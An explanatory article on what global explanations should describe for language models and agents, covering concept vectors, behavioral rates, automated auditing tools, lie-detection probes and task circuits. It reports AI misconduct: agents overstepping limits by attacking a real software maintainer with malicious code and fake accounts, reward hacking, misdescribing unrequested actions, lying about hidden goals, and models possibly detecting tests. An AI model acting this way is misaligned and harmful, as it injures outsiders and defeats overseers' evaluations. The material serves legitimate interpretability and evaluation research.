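# What a global explanation should describe when an AI system has no fixed output classes

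## Why does "class" stop working as the thing explained?

Explainable AI is the study of how to explain, in terms people can follow, why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. Most of its methods were developed for classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph or a loan application and return one label from a fixed list. A local explanation accounts for one such output. A global explanation accounts for the model's behavior across all its inputs, and for a classifier it usually describes what the model treats as a member of each class. Large language models write free text, and agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) carry out courses of action. Neither has a list of output classes, so a global explanation must describe something else. Researchers' proposals include behaviors, tasks, personas, goals and learned internal features. Classes contribute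 more to an explanation than is obvious, and how well any of these alternatives can replace them depends on what those contributions are.

### Explaining a classifier class by class

*MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) separates three questions about a model that names the animal in a picture. The global question is which features the model relies on overall, and the answer might be a ranking with skin color at the top. The class question is which features go with which label, such as eyes for many cats and ears for many dogs. The local question is why the model gave a particular picture its label. For example, it might label a cat a dog because the cat's skin is white and the model associates white skin with dogs. The class-level answer is often the most useful for understanding the model, because a ranking over the whole dataset mixes the reasons for different animals.

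In practice, "global explanation" has come to mean an explanation of each class. The instructions to participants in *GnnXemplar* (2025), a study of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, define a global explanation as one explanation per class of nodes and a local one as one explanation per node. Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, likewise define global explanations as describing a classifier's general behavior for an entire class. This shortcut is harmless when there are few classes and every output falls into one of them, because explaining each class then explains everything the model can output.

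*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how such an explanation works. It presents a method for measuring how much a concept such as stripes matters to a label such as "zebra". A neural network computes in stages called layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for a given input. (A language model computes one such vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word.) The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A classifier that detects a property from activations in this way is called a probe. The probe's boundary is a flat surface, and the vector at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side,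 is the "concept activation vector". This vector is an example of a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for some property.

Next comes a small push. Let $f(x)$ be the activation for a zebra picture $x$, let $v$ be the stripes direction, and let $h$ be the score that the rest of the network computes for "zebra" from that activation. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

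$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, moving the activation slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra score for picture $x$, which is a local result. The class-level result is the fraction of all zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

A probe trained on any two sets of pictures will find some direction, meaningful or not, so Kim and colleagues typically retrained the probe 500 times, each time against new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In a standard image classifier, this check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer, and left "striped" as the most important concept. They also tried the method on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and it produced a result doctors can use. A kind of aneurysm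 typical of higher grades counted toward grade 1, which was consistent with the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate.

### What the classes contributed

The procedure cannot start without the label "zebra", which the analyst uses to choose both which pictures to average over and which score to differentiate. The label can serve both purposes because class labels have four properties. First, designers fix them in advance; Georgara and colleagues define a classifier as a rule from inputs to a given set $\{l_1, \ldots, l_q\}$. Second, together they cover every output the model can give. Third, they do not overlap (some classifiers assign several labels at once, but then each label is a yes-or-no class of its own). Fourth, anyone can check which label the model predicted by reading the output, without making a judgment.

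Definitions also leave out, perhaps because it is so obvious, that somebody wanted to know about these classes. A hospital builds a model that grades eye disease because the grades matter to it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) stresses that people rarely ask only why P happened. They ask why P happened rather than Q. A list of labels supplies the Q, so a user can ask why the model chose "zebra" rather than "horse".

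### What breaks for a generator

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights (its internal parameters) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they turn this predictor into an assistant, for instance by reinforcement learning from human ratings. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, either during post-training or after it.

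*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an older way of using language models, in which developers added a small output layer to a pre-trained model and fine-tuned it for one job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Explaining a model class by class still worked for these systems. An assistant that answers in free text has no such layer, so it has no fixed classes to explain.

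A language model does have classes of a kind. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) observes that each generation step is formally a classification over the vocabulary. Tokens have all four properties, including that the list is fixed in advance, exactly one token comes next, and anyone can read which. A global explanation of these classes would have perhaps 100,000 entries, each describing the contexts in which the model writes a certain token, such as the comma or "the". Even if every entry were true, someone who wants to know why the model refuses some medical questions would not find the answer there.

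Whole answers are closer to what people ask about, but there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, which is about the length of one sentence. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) counts roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. He notes that one can write out a classifier's probabilities over a thousand labels in full, whereas a language model "admits no such list".

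Nearly all of these strings will never occur, so a "class" consisting of one string has hardly any members to generalize over. Kim and colleagues computed a fraction over all zebra pictures, but the same fraction here would be computed over one or two cases. The strings also differ in ways that don't matter. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" are different strings that express the same refusal. Somebody has to group such strings, which the label list used to do.

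More formal definitions have the same problem. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the original well over the region of inputs where people mean to use it, and a local explanation as one that does so within some distance of a single input. The definition doesn't mention classes, but "approximates well" requires a measure of error. For a classifier, this is easy to measure by counting the inputs on which the two models give different labels. When the outputs are paragraphs, one must first decide which differences count as disagreement. Chance makes the comparison harder, because a language model computes probabilities and a sampling rule draws from them, so the same prompt can give a different answer on the next run. As Aboulalaâ points out, the whole distribution then matters, including the unlikely outputs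 that users of a classifier ignore.

Even local explanation becomes ambiguous when a model generates text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, examines feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. A classifier has one output to explain, but a generator feeds each token it writes back in as input, so "the output" can mean several things. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is what helped the model predict "noir" as the next token, the French words before it deserve much of the credit. If the question is which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", the answer is "black". We could also ask what in the prompt accounts for the whole French sentence. Nguyen ran a single attribution method on 120 factual questions and found that, when every earlier token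 could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it and the user's question 25%. This doesn't show that the user's question hardly mattered, because the percentages describe what helped predict the next token, not how much the answer depended on the prompt.

Treating a text as a series of word-level classifications and summing the attributions does not obviously help, because scores from different output words are not inherently comparable, according to a finding reported in *Usable XAI* (2024). Local explanations dominate in language research, perhaps because individual predictions are, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), easier to inspect and validate. Surveys do still define global explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a broad understanding of how the model works overall, and Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking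 Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe it as explaining the model in its entirety. Under the old definition, "one explanation per class", an analyst knew to write a separate entry for each class. The new definitions don't specify what should get its own entry.

### What breaks for an agent

"Class" fits an agent even less well, because an agent's output is a course of action and the model produces only part of it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole run of an agent, called a trajectory, as the thing to explain. The agent starts in some internal state, takes an action and observes what comes back from outside. This puts it in a new state, from which it acts again, until the run ends. Suppose an agent is told to move a customer to an earlier flight. If the booking system reports a free seat, the run ends in a rebooking. If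 it reports an error, the same model with the same instruction may retry, issue a refund or give up. A description of what the agent does therefore has to include the circumstances in which it acts. Two runs with no step in common may also have the same result, a customer on an earlier flight.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanation methods for classifiers and for agents. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked features consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which broad aspects of behavior were associated with success over many runs, but they could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given failed run. To do that, the researchers had another language model read the log of each run, without knowing the result, and mark which faults from a list appeared in it, such as wrong use of a tool. One fault,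 losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success.

The list of faults takes the place of labels but lacks some of their properties. The researchers chose the list, one run can show several faults, a successful run can show none, and a judge must decide whether a fault is present.

### An attempt to rebuild classes from tokens

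In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) tried to recover classes by sorting token-level explanations of models that write computer code, using a method called CodeQ. Code is a favorable case because programming languages have a grammar, so a parser can identify whether a token belongs to a loop, a condition, an operator or a comment.

CodeQ first explains single tokens. To find out why the model wrote "else", it starts with an empty context and adds back earlier tokens one at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the probability of "else", until the model predicts "else" again. The tokens added so far are the rationale. Models behave erratically on text full of gaps, so the researchers first fine-tuned theirs on inputs with missing words. Strictly speaking, the explanation describes this fine-tuned model. CodeQ then replaces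 each token with its syntactic category, which reduces a table of which earlier tokens supported each predicted token to a much smaller table of categories. Finally, it averages or otherwise summarizes these tables over thousands of samples. For Python completion, the researchers used 400 prompts with 30 samples each, or 12,000 generated sequences.

Khati and colleagues cite a drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, as evidence that the categories capture something. Across four sets of prompts, entropy fell from 18–21 bits for tokens to about 10 bits for categories. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because merging outcomes can never raise entropy, and sorting the same tokens into arbitrary bins would lower it too.

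Their main finding is that the model relies on surface syntax. On one set of prompts, tokens in the "structural" category served as rationales about 69,000 times per trial, and loop tokens about 260 times. This gap also calls for caution, because loop keywords are rare in code and, in the same data, the median probability attached to loop rationales (0.092) is higher than that for structural ones (0.064). The comparison with people is better evidence. The researchers asked 37 participants experienced in programming and machine learning to mark the tokens responsible for a given output. The overlap with the model's rationales, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens that either side marked, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for writing tests.

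So CodeQ does produce a global explanation of a generator, with a fixed list of entries that a machine can check. But the summary discards the order of the tokens, and Khati and colleagues acknowledge that other category schemes are possible and could change the results. They also worked with small models, of 110 and 400 million parameters. The deeper limit is that the categories describe the pieces of a program rather than what it does, so a script that deletes a folder can have the same mix of loops and conditions as one that backs it up. For ordinary prose, the nearest equivalent would be parts of speech, but few people have asked what makes a chatbot produce a particular part of speech.

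### Naming what to explain, and explaining it

In the zebra case, the analyst used "stripes" to explain the class "zebra." The two were easy to tell apart because "zebra" came from the label list and "stripes" came from the analyst's own collection of pictures.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the thing explained from what explains it. An explanation answers a why-question about a phenomenon. For neural networks, they argue, the phenomenon is how the model generalizes, meaning its observable behavior on inputs that were not in its training data. The model's internal variables, or features, explain that behavior. Features can't be observed directly, so researchers must posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

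Without a fixed list of labels, a candidate unit may be something to explain or something to explain it with. A behavior such as flattery is a natural thing to explain, while the directions that a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to break activations into many reusable parts) finds are natural things to explain it with. Some candidates can serve as both. "The model has a sycophantic persona" can summarize many flattering answers, and it can also be a claim that something inside the model causes them. If it is only a summary, it doesn't explain the flattery, and "It flatters people because it is sycophantic" just repeats the observation.

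### Four tests for a unit

The first test is coverage, meaning how much of the model's output or internal computation a list of units accounts for. Classes had full coverage by construction. A list of behaviors that fits 700 out of 1,000 sampled conversations covers 70% of them, and that figure would change with the sample. Coverage also matters for single explanations. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans, where income may be enough to explain the result for one applicant but have little relevance globally if the model's other decisions depend on combinations of features.

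Uniqueness means that different analysts, methods or settings arrive at the same units. Research on circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that reproduce some behavior by themselves, gives reason to doubt that they do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks and found many circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, each with several valid interpretations of what it computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found different circuits for one task, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they were functionally interchangeable, so this failure of uniqueness is fairly mild. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also measured interchangeability and found that its circuits lacked it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer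 and less common when it is confident. It also found that two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and swapping in a value from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Whether any one unit is the right one remains in dispute. Tokens fully pass both of these tests, so passing them cannot be enough.

An explanation is less likely to pass a test of prediction by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a good explanation compresses observations in a way that lets one predict new data. Kim and colleagues tested this by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. If the concept scores were right, they should closely match each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, and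 they did. For cabs, the scores indicated that the networks relied mainly on the picture, and accuracy stayed high without captions. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which are local explanations that highlight the pixels important to one prediction. From these maps, people correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

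A description can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what goes on inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose steps also match the model's internal steps. The test of causal effect is aimed at the second kind, checking whether changing the unit inside the model changes the output as the description says it should. The small push toward "striped" was a first version of this test, but that push was infinitesimal. *Best of both worlds* (2021) objects that a high sensitivity shows only that the score would respond to such a push, not what role the direction played in the model's actual decision. Steering uses a large push. The researcher adds a sizable multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and watches the output. If a direction stands for flattery, adding it should make a language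 model's answers more flattering and subtracting it should make them less so, with the rest of the answer roughly intact. The last condition matters because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow.

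## Can behaviors be the unit?

A behavior is a property that someone can judge present or absent in a transcript, the written record of a conversation or an agent's run. Refusing a request and praising a bad poem are both behaviors. Behaviors are the most direct replacement for classes because people already ask about them and can observe them without access to the model's internals. Like class labels, they group differently worded answers, though someone has to judge which answers belong together.

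### A rate needs a distribution

A language model samples its answers, so a single transcript shows little about how it generally behaves. Researchers therefore estimate a rate. Let $D$ be a distribution of prompts and $M$ the model. Let $b(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge finds the behavior in the transcript $y$ that grows out of prompt $x$, and 0 if not. The rate is the average of these judgements:

$$r(b, M, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, b(x, y) \,\right]$$

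The rate of a behavior depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. Suppose a model flatters 40% of users who share their own writing and 1% of everyone else. If 5% of its users share their writing, its overall rate is about 3%. On a test set where half the prompts contain the user's writing, the rate is about 20%. Both figures are correct, so a reported rate is meaningless unless it specifies the users or prompts it covers.

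The share of pictures that a classifier labels "zebra" also depends on which pictures it is given, but nobody offers that share as an explanation of the class. Kim and colleagues' concept scores described what counted toward the label. A list of behaviors comes closer to such a description when it gives a separate rate for each circumstance, like the 40% and the 1% here.

### Behaviors named in advance

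The oldest way to build a behavioral account is to choose a behavior, write prompts that might bring it out, and count how often it appears. Writing the prompts by hand is slow. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 as early examples of evaluations in which language models do some of the work, such as writing the test questions. A fixed set of questions specifies $D$, so anyone can rerun the evaluation, but it becomes less informative once the questions enter training data.

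Newer tools generate the whole conversation. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. A language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the target model calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 seeds and two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each target model. It warns that the absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could plausibly provoke a given behavior, and it calls that proportion "largely arbitrary". The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

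Petri is used for broad exploration, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behavior at a time, starting from a written description. One agent interprets the description, a second invents scenarios, a third plays them out against the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite this rate with the configuration file that produced it, which amounts to asking them to state $D$.

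Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviors, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom indirectly. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as growing steadily more peppy, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often. The best judge's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

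The rates are less steady. When Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and changed only the model that played them out, the gap between the peppy model and the ordinary one shrank from about 6 points to 1. Slater and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Petri when they studied reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. For one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. For another pairing, giving the auditor records of the target's earlier behavior raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of a paper on reward hacking, so the auditor probably got ideas for scenarios from the records rather than facts about the target. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy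 or compliance with harmful requests.

An automated auditor is part of $D$ in the formula, so changing the auditor changes what the rate measures. Comparisons between models depend somewhat less on the auditor. In Bloom's test of whether models favor themselves when judging, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate under nearly every configuration, although the order of the other models changed with the evaluator's reasoning effort.

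### Behaviors nobody named

A list of behaviors written in advance contains only what its writers thought of. The alternative is to look for recurring behaviors in transcripts. Anthropic's researchers did this by reading transcripts to find out why Grok 4 scored high on deceiving users in Petri. They noticed that the model often took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned.

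A language model can do the reading on a larger scale. It lists ten or twenty notable properties of each user message, passage of reasoning and answer, such as "backtracks in reasoning" or "uses placeholders". A second program converts each phrase into a vector and groups phrases with similar meanings, and a language model names the groups. When researchers ran this procedure on 100,000 chats, most of the groups described something coherent. Some described behaviors that few people would have thought to test for, such as reasoning about how many tokens the model had left.

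Each group is only a candidate behavior until the analyst phrases it as a yes-or-no question and has a judge answer it on new transcripts to measure its rate. New transcripts matter because the search covers so many candidates. Among 20,000 properties with no connection to, say, the user's age, about 1,000 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

Discovery improves coverage, but the groups in that experiment did poorly on prediction. The researchers tried to predict the answer's properties from those of the user's message, and mostly failed. They succeeded only in obvious cases, such as Portuguese answers to Portuguese messages. The list therefore described what the model had done but was little help in predicting when it would do it again, perhaps because a dozen short phrases leave out too much of the message. Uniqueness is also doubtful, because the analyst chooses both the number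 of groups and how to word the request for "notable" properties.

### How many samples a rare behavior needs

Neither approach finds a behavior that never occurs in the sample. If a behavior has rate $r$ and the samples are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss it is $(1-r)^n$. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts,

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

so 1,000 samples miss it entirely about 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, one needs

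$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995,$$

or about 3,000 samples. Read the other way, an evaluator who has seen nothing in $n$ samples can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. A run of 362 transcripts, the size of Anthropic's Petri run, would miss a one-in-a-thousand behavior about 70% of the time if the transcripts were random draws. In a service that handles ten million conversations a day, the same behavior would occur 10,000 times a day.

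The real situation is worse because samples are rarely independent and judges can make errors. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to run 1,500 audits of each model, with 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure, and the scores clustered by kind. If scores within a kind had a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,500 audits would estimate the average about as precisely as 140 independent ones. If the behavior occurs in one of 1,000 transcripts, a judge that wrongly reports it in 1% of clean transcripts will produce about ten false reports alongside the one true case.

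Auditors try to provoke a behavior rather than wait for it. This makes rare behaviors easier to find, but the measured rate no longer describes ordinary use. When an audit finds nothing, the strength of that evidence also depends on how well the auditors searched. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case. This limits how common sabotage can be in scenarios like theirs, but it is much weaker evidence about scenarios they did not build.

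### Reading a behavior from activations

A judge sees only the text. A probe looks for the behavior in the model's activations, which is much cheaper than having a large model read every transcript and might reveal something that the text does not. The training data are like those for stripes, with transcripts in place of pictures: some show the behavior ($b_i = 1$), others do not ($b_i = 0$), and each has one activation vector $a_i$. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, this is the average over the tokens of the response, except the last five, at a single layer. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which models the probability of the behavior as

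$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_i + c)}}$$

and chooses the direction $w$ and the constant $c$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[\, b_i \ln p_i + (1 - b_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents of the training data. A simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{b_i = 1} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{b_i = 0} a_i ,$$

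where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of transcripts with and without the behavior. The score of a new transcript is then $w \cdot a$. Logistic regression will use any difference that helps to separate the two groups, while the difference of means records how they differ on average, whether or not each part of that difference is useful. (Researchers build persona vectors by the same subtraction.)

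High accuracy can come from the probe rather than the model. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe trained on fewer transcripts than dimensions can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Testing on new transcripts catches most of this. Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control in 2019, training the same probe on arbitrary labels that it could learn only by memorizing. For a behavior, one might assign each topic a label by coin flip and give that label to every transcript on the topic. If a probe has 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, its accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorize topics.

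This control does not rule out that a probe is detecting a real property that merely accompanies the behavior. To collect lies, researchers often instruct a model to lie, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested for this by inserting responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished contexts in which the model had been told to lie from those in which it had not.

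The same weakness appears outside controlled tests. Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 when separating a 70-billion-parameter model's instructed lies from truthful answers, but at its working threshold it flagged only 2% of the lies the model told without being instructed to.

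von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other properties that such probes might be tracking. In one test they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer breaks the formatting instruction and the false one obeys it, so a probe that has really learned to detect obedience gets them the wrong way round. Two similar tests set truth against how likely the model was to give the answer and against the beliefs of a character it was playing. All eight of the earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three.

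Better training data seems to help a lot. A month later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, released 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the last answer contains a "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes to be false. In many transcripts, the model gives a truthful or deceptive answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and then replies truthfully or deceptively. All four combinations occur, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that something earlier in the conversation was false. On tests in which agents secretly pursued a side task, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agents' actions. These probes were larger than a logistic regression and took input from many layers and tokens at once. The training data are mostly artificial, and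 few of the transcripts contain reasoning.

An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows a limit of behaviors as a unit. They took two models that both denied having a hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. No judge could have distinguished the models using only the text. If lying means saying what one believes to be false, it is not strictly a behavior, because whether a statement is a lie depends on something outside the transcript.

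A high AUROC is also less useful than it looks when the behavior is rare. A probe for falsification by agents in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but when its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs with falsification. Suppose the same percentages held for whole transcripts and one in 1,000 contained falsification. Among 100,000 transcripts, the probe would catch about 19 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

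### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

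That suggests the model may have attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which UK AISI published in October. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then had the model continue from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, using simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

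After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would cause harm. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it went on with the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, including runs in which it only prepared a further attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

So "says that the attack would do harm" and "attacks" are separate behaviors, and an account based on the model's answers would have predicted restraint. The result also counts against the simple explanation, because information that changed what the model said about the target did not change what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favoring conclusions that let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and all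 the clearly invalid ones favored the answer "simulated". For instance, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the question. Six of seven frequently attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap.

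### What a rate leaves unexplained

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The last two have the same rate, but Opus 5.5's written reasons for holding back were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's were mainly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. If the obstacles disappeared, one would expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often and Opus 5.5 to behave much as before. That prediction depends on why each model held back, which can't be inferred from the 0% rate. The models' written reasoning is also only behavior, and it may not reflect what drove their choices.

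The rate may also change when a model suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of these runs. Anthropic's later models attacked far less and raised this possibility far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. More realistic tests reduce the problem. Rewriting seeds and filtering out implausible auditor messages cut the rate at which Claude models voiced such suspicions in Petri by a median of 47%, and Anthropic has since introduced an add-on that runs audits with a model's real system prompt and software. These measures address suspicions that a model states, and researchers have begun to look for unstated ones in activations. Taking more samples does not help, because every sample comes from a test and the question is about prompts that are not tests.

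Finally, the definition leaves open how finely to divide behaviors. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of the hacking exercises and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%, so its rate of "attacking outsiders" depends on which step counts as an attack. (Many of its runs also ended early for lack of space, which may account for part of the difference.) It is also unclear whether the model's internals can show where one behavior ends and another begins. If all lies had a common internal mark, a probe trained on some lies should detect the rest. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), however, a logistic regression's AUROC ranged from 0.31, worse than guessing, to 0.84 across different sets of lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by contrast, probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. "Deception" may be one word for several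 internal processes, or the training data may have been too narrow. Hollinsworth and colleagues achieved better transfer with varied data, which supports the second explanation.

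## Can tasks be the unit?

A task is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, which makes it the closest of the candidates to an output class. An evaluator can collect inputs, write down the right answer to each and compute a score. Anyone can check whether 44 + 22 equals 66, whereas deciding whether an answer is flattering or deceptive takes judgment. People also care about tasks because they mostly choose a model for what it can do.

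Researchers explain tasks in two different ways. They look inside the model for the mechanism that performs a task, or they rate what each task demands and compare the ratings with the model's abilities.

### A vector that switches a task on

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model writes "small", although nobody has named the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. (An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving each earlier token a weight.) To build the function vector for a task $t$, researchers pick the set $H$ of heads that matter most to performance, average each head's output at the last token over many prompts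 that demonstrate $t$, and add up the averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h(t)$$

They then add $v_t$ to the activations at the last token of a prompt without examples, such as "simple:". If the vector stands for "give the opposite", the model should write "complex". This is steering toward a task instead of a trait. Todd and colleagues found strong effects across a range of tasks and models when they added the vector in the middle layers, even in ordinary prose that didn't resemble a list of examples. To some extent, they could also trigger a more complex task by summing vectors.

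Function vectors therefore do well on the test of causal effect, but they explain little about how the model finds an opposite, because adding the vector starts the task and the rest of the network computes the answer. The method is also sensitive to where researchers take the vector from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 study of when such vectors form, found that they were effective mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not yet get the effect at all in Gemma 3 models.

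### The circuit for one kind of sentence

Researchers who study task circuits try to fill in the missing steps. The classic example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues analyzed in 2022 in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) summarizes the algorithm as finding all the names, removing the duplicates and outputting the rest.

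Wang and colleagues assigned the steps to groups of attention heads. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads use this to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, the subject of the second clause. "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other groups assist them, including "previous token" heads, which attend from each token to the one before it.

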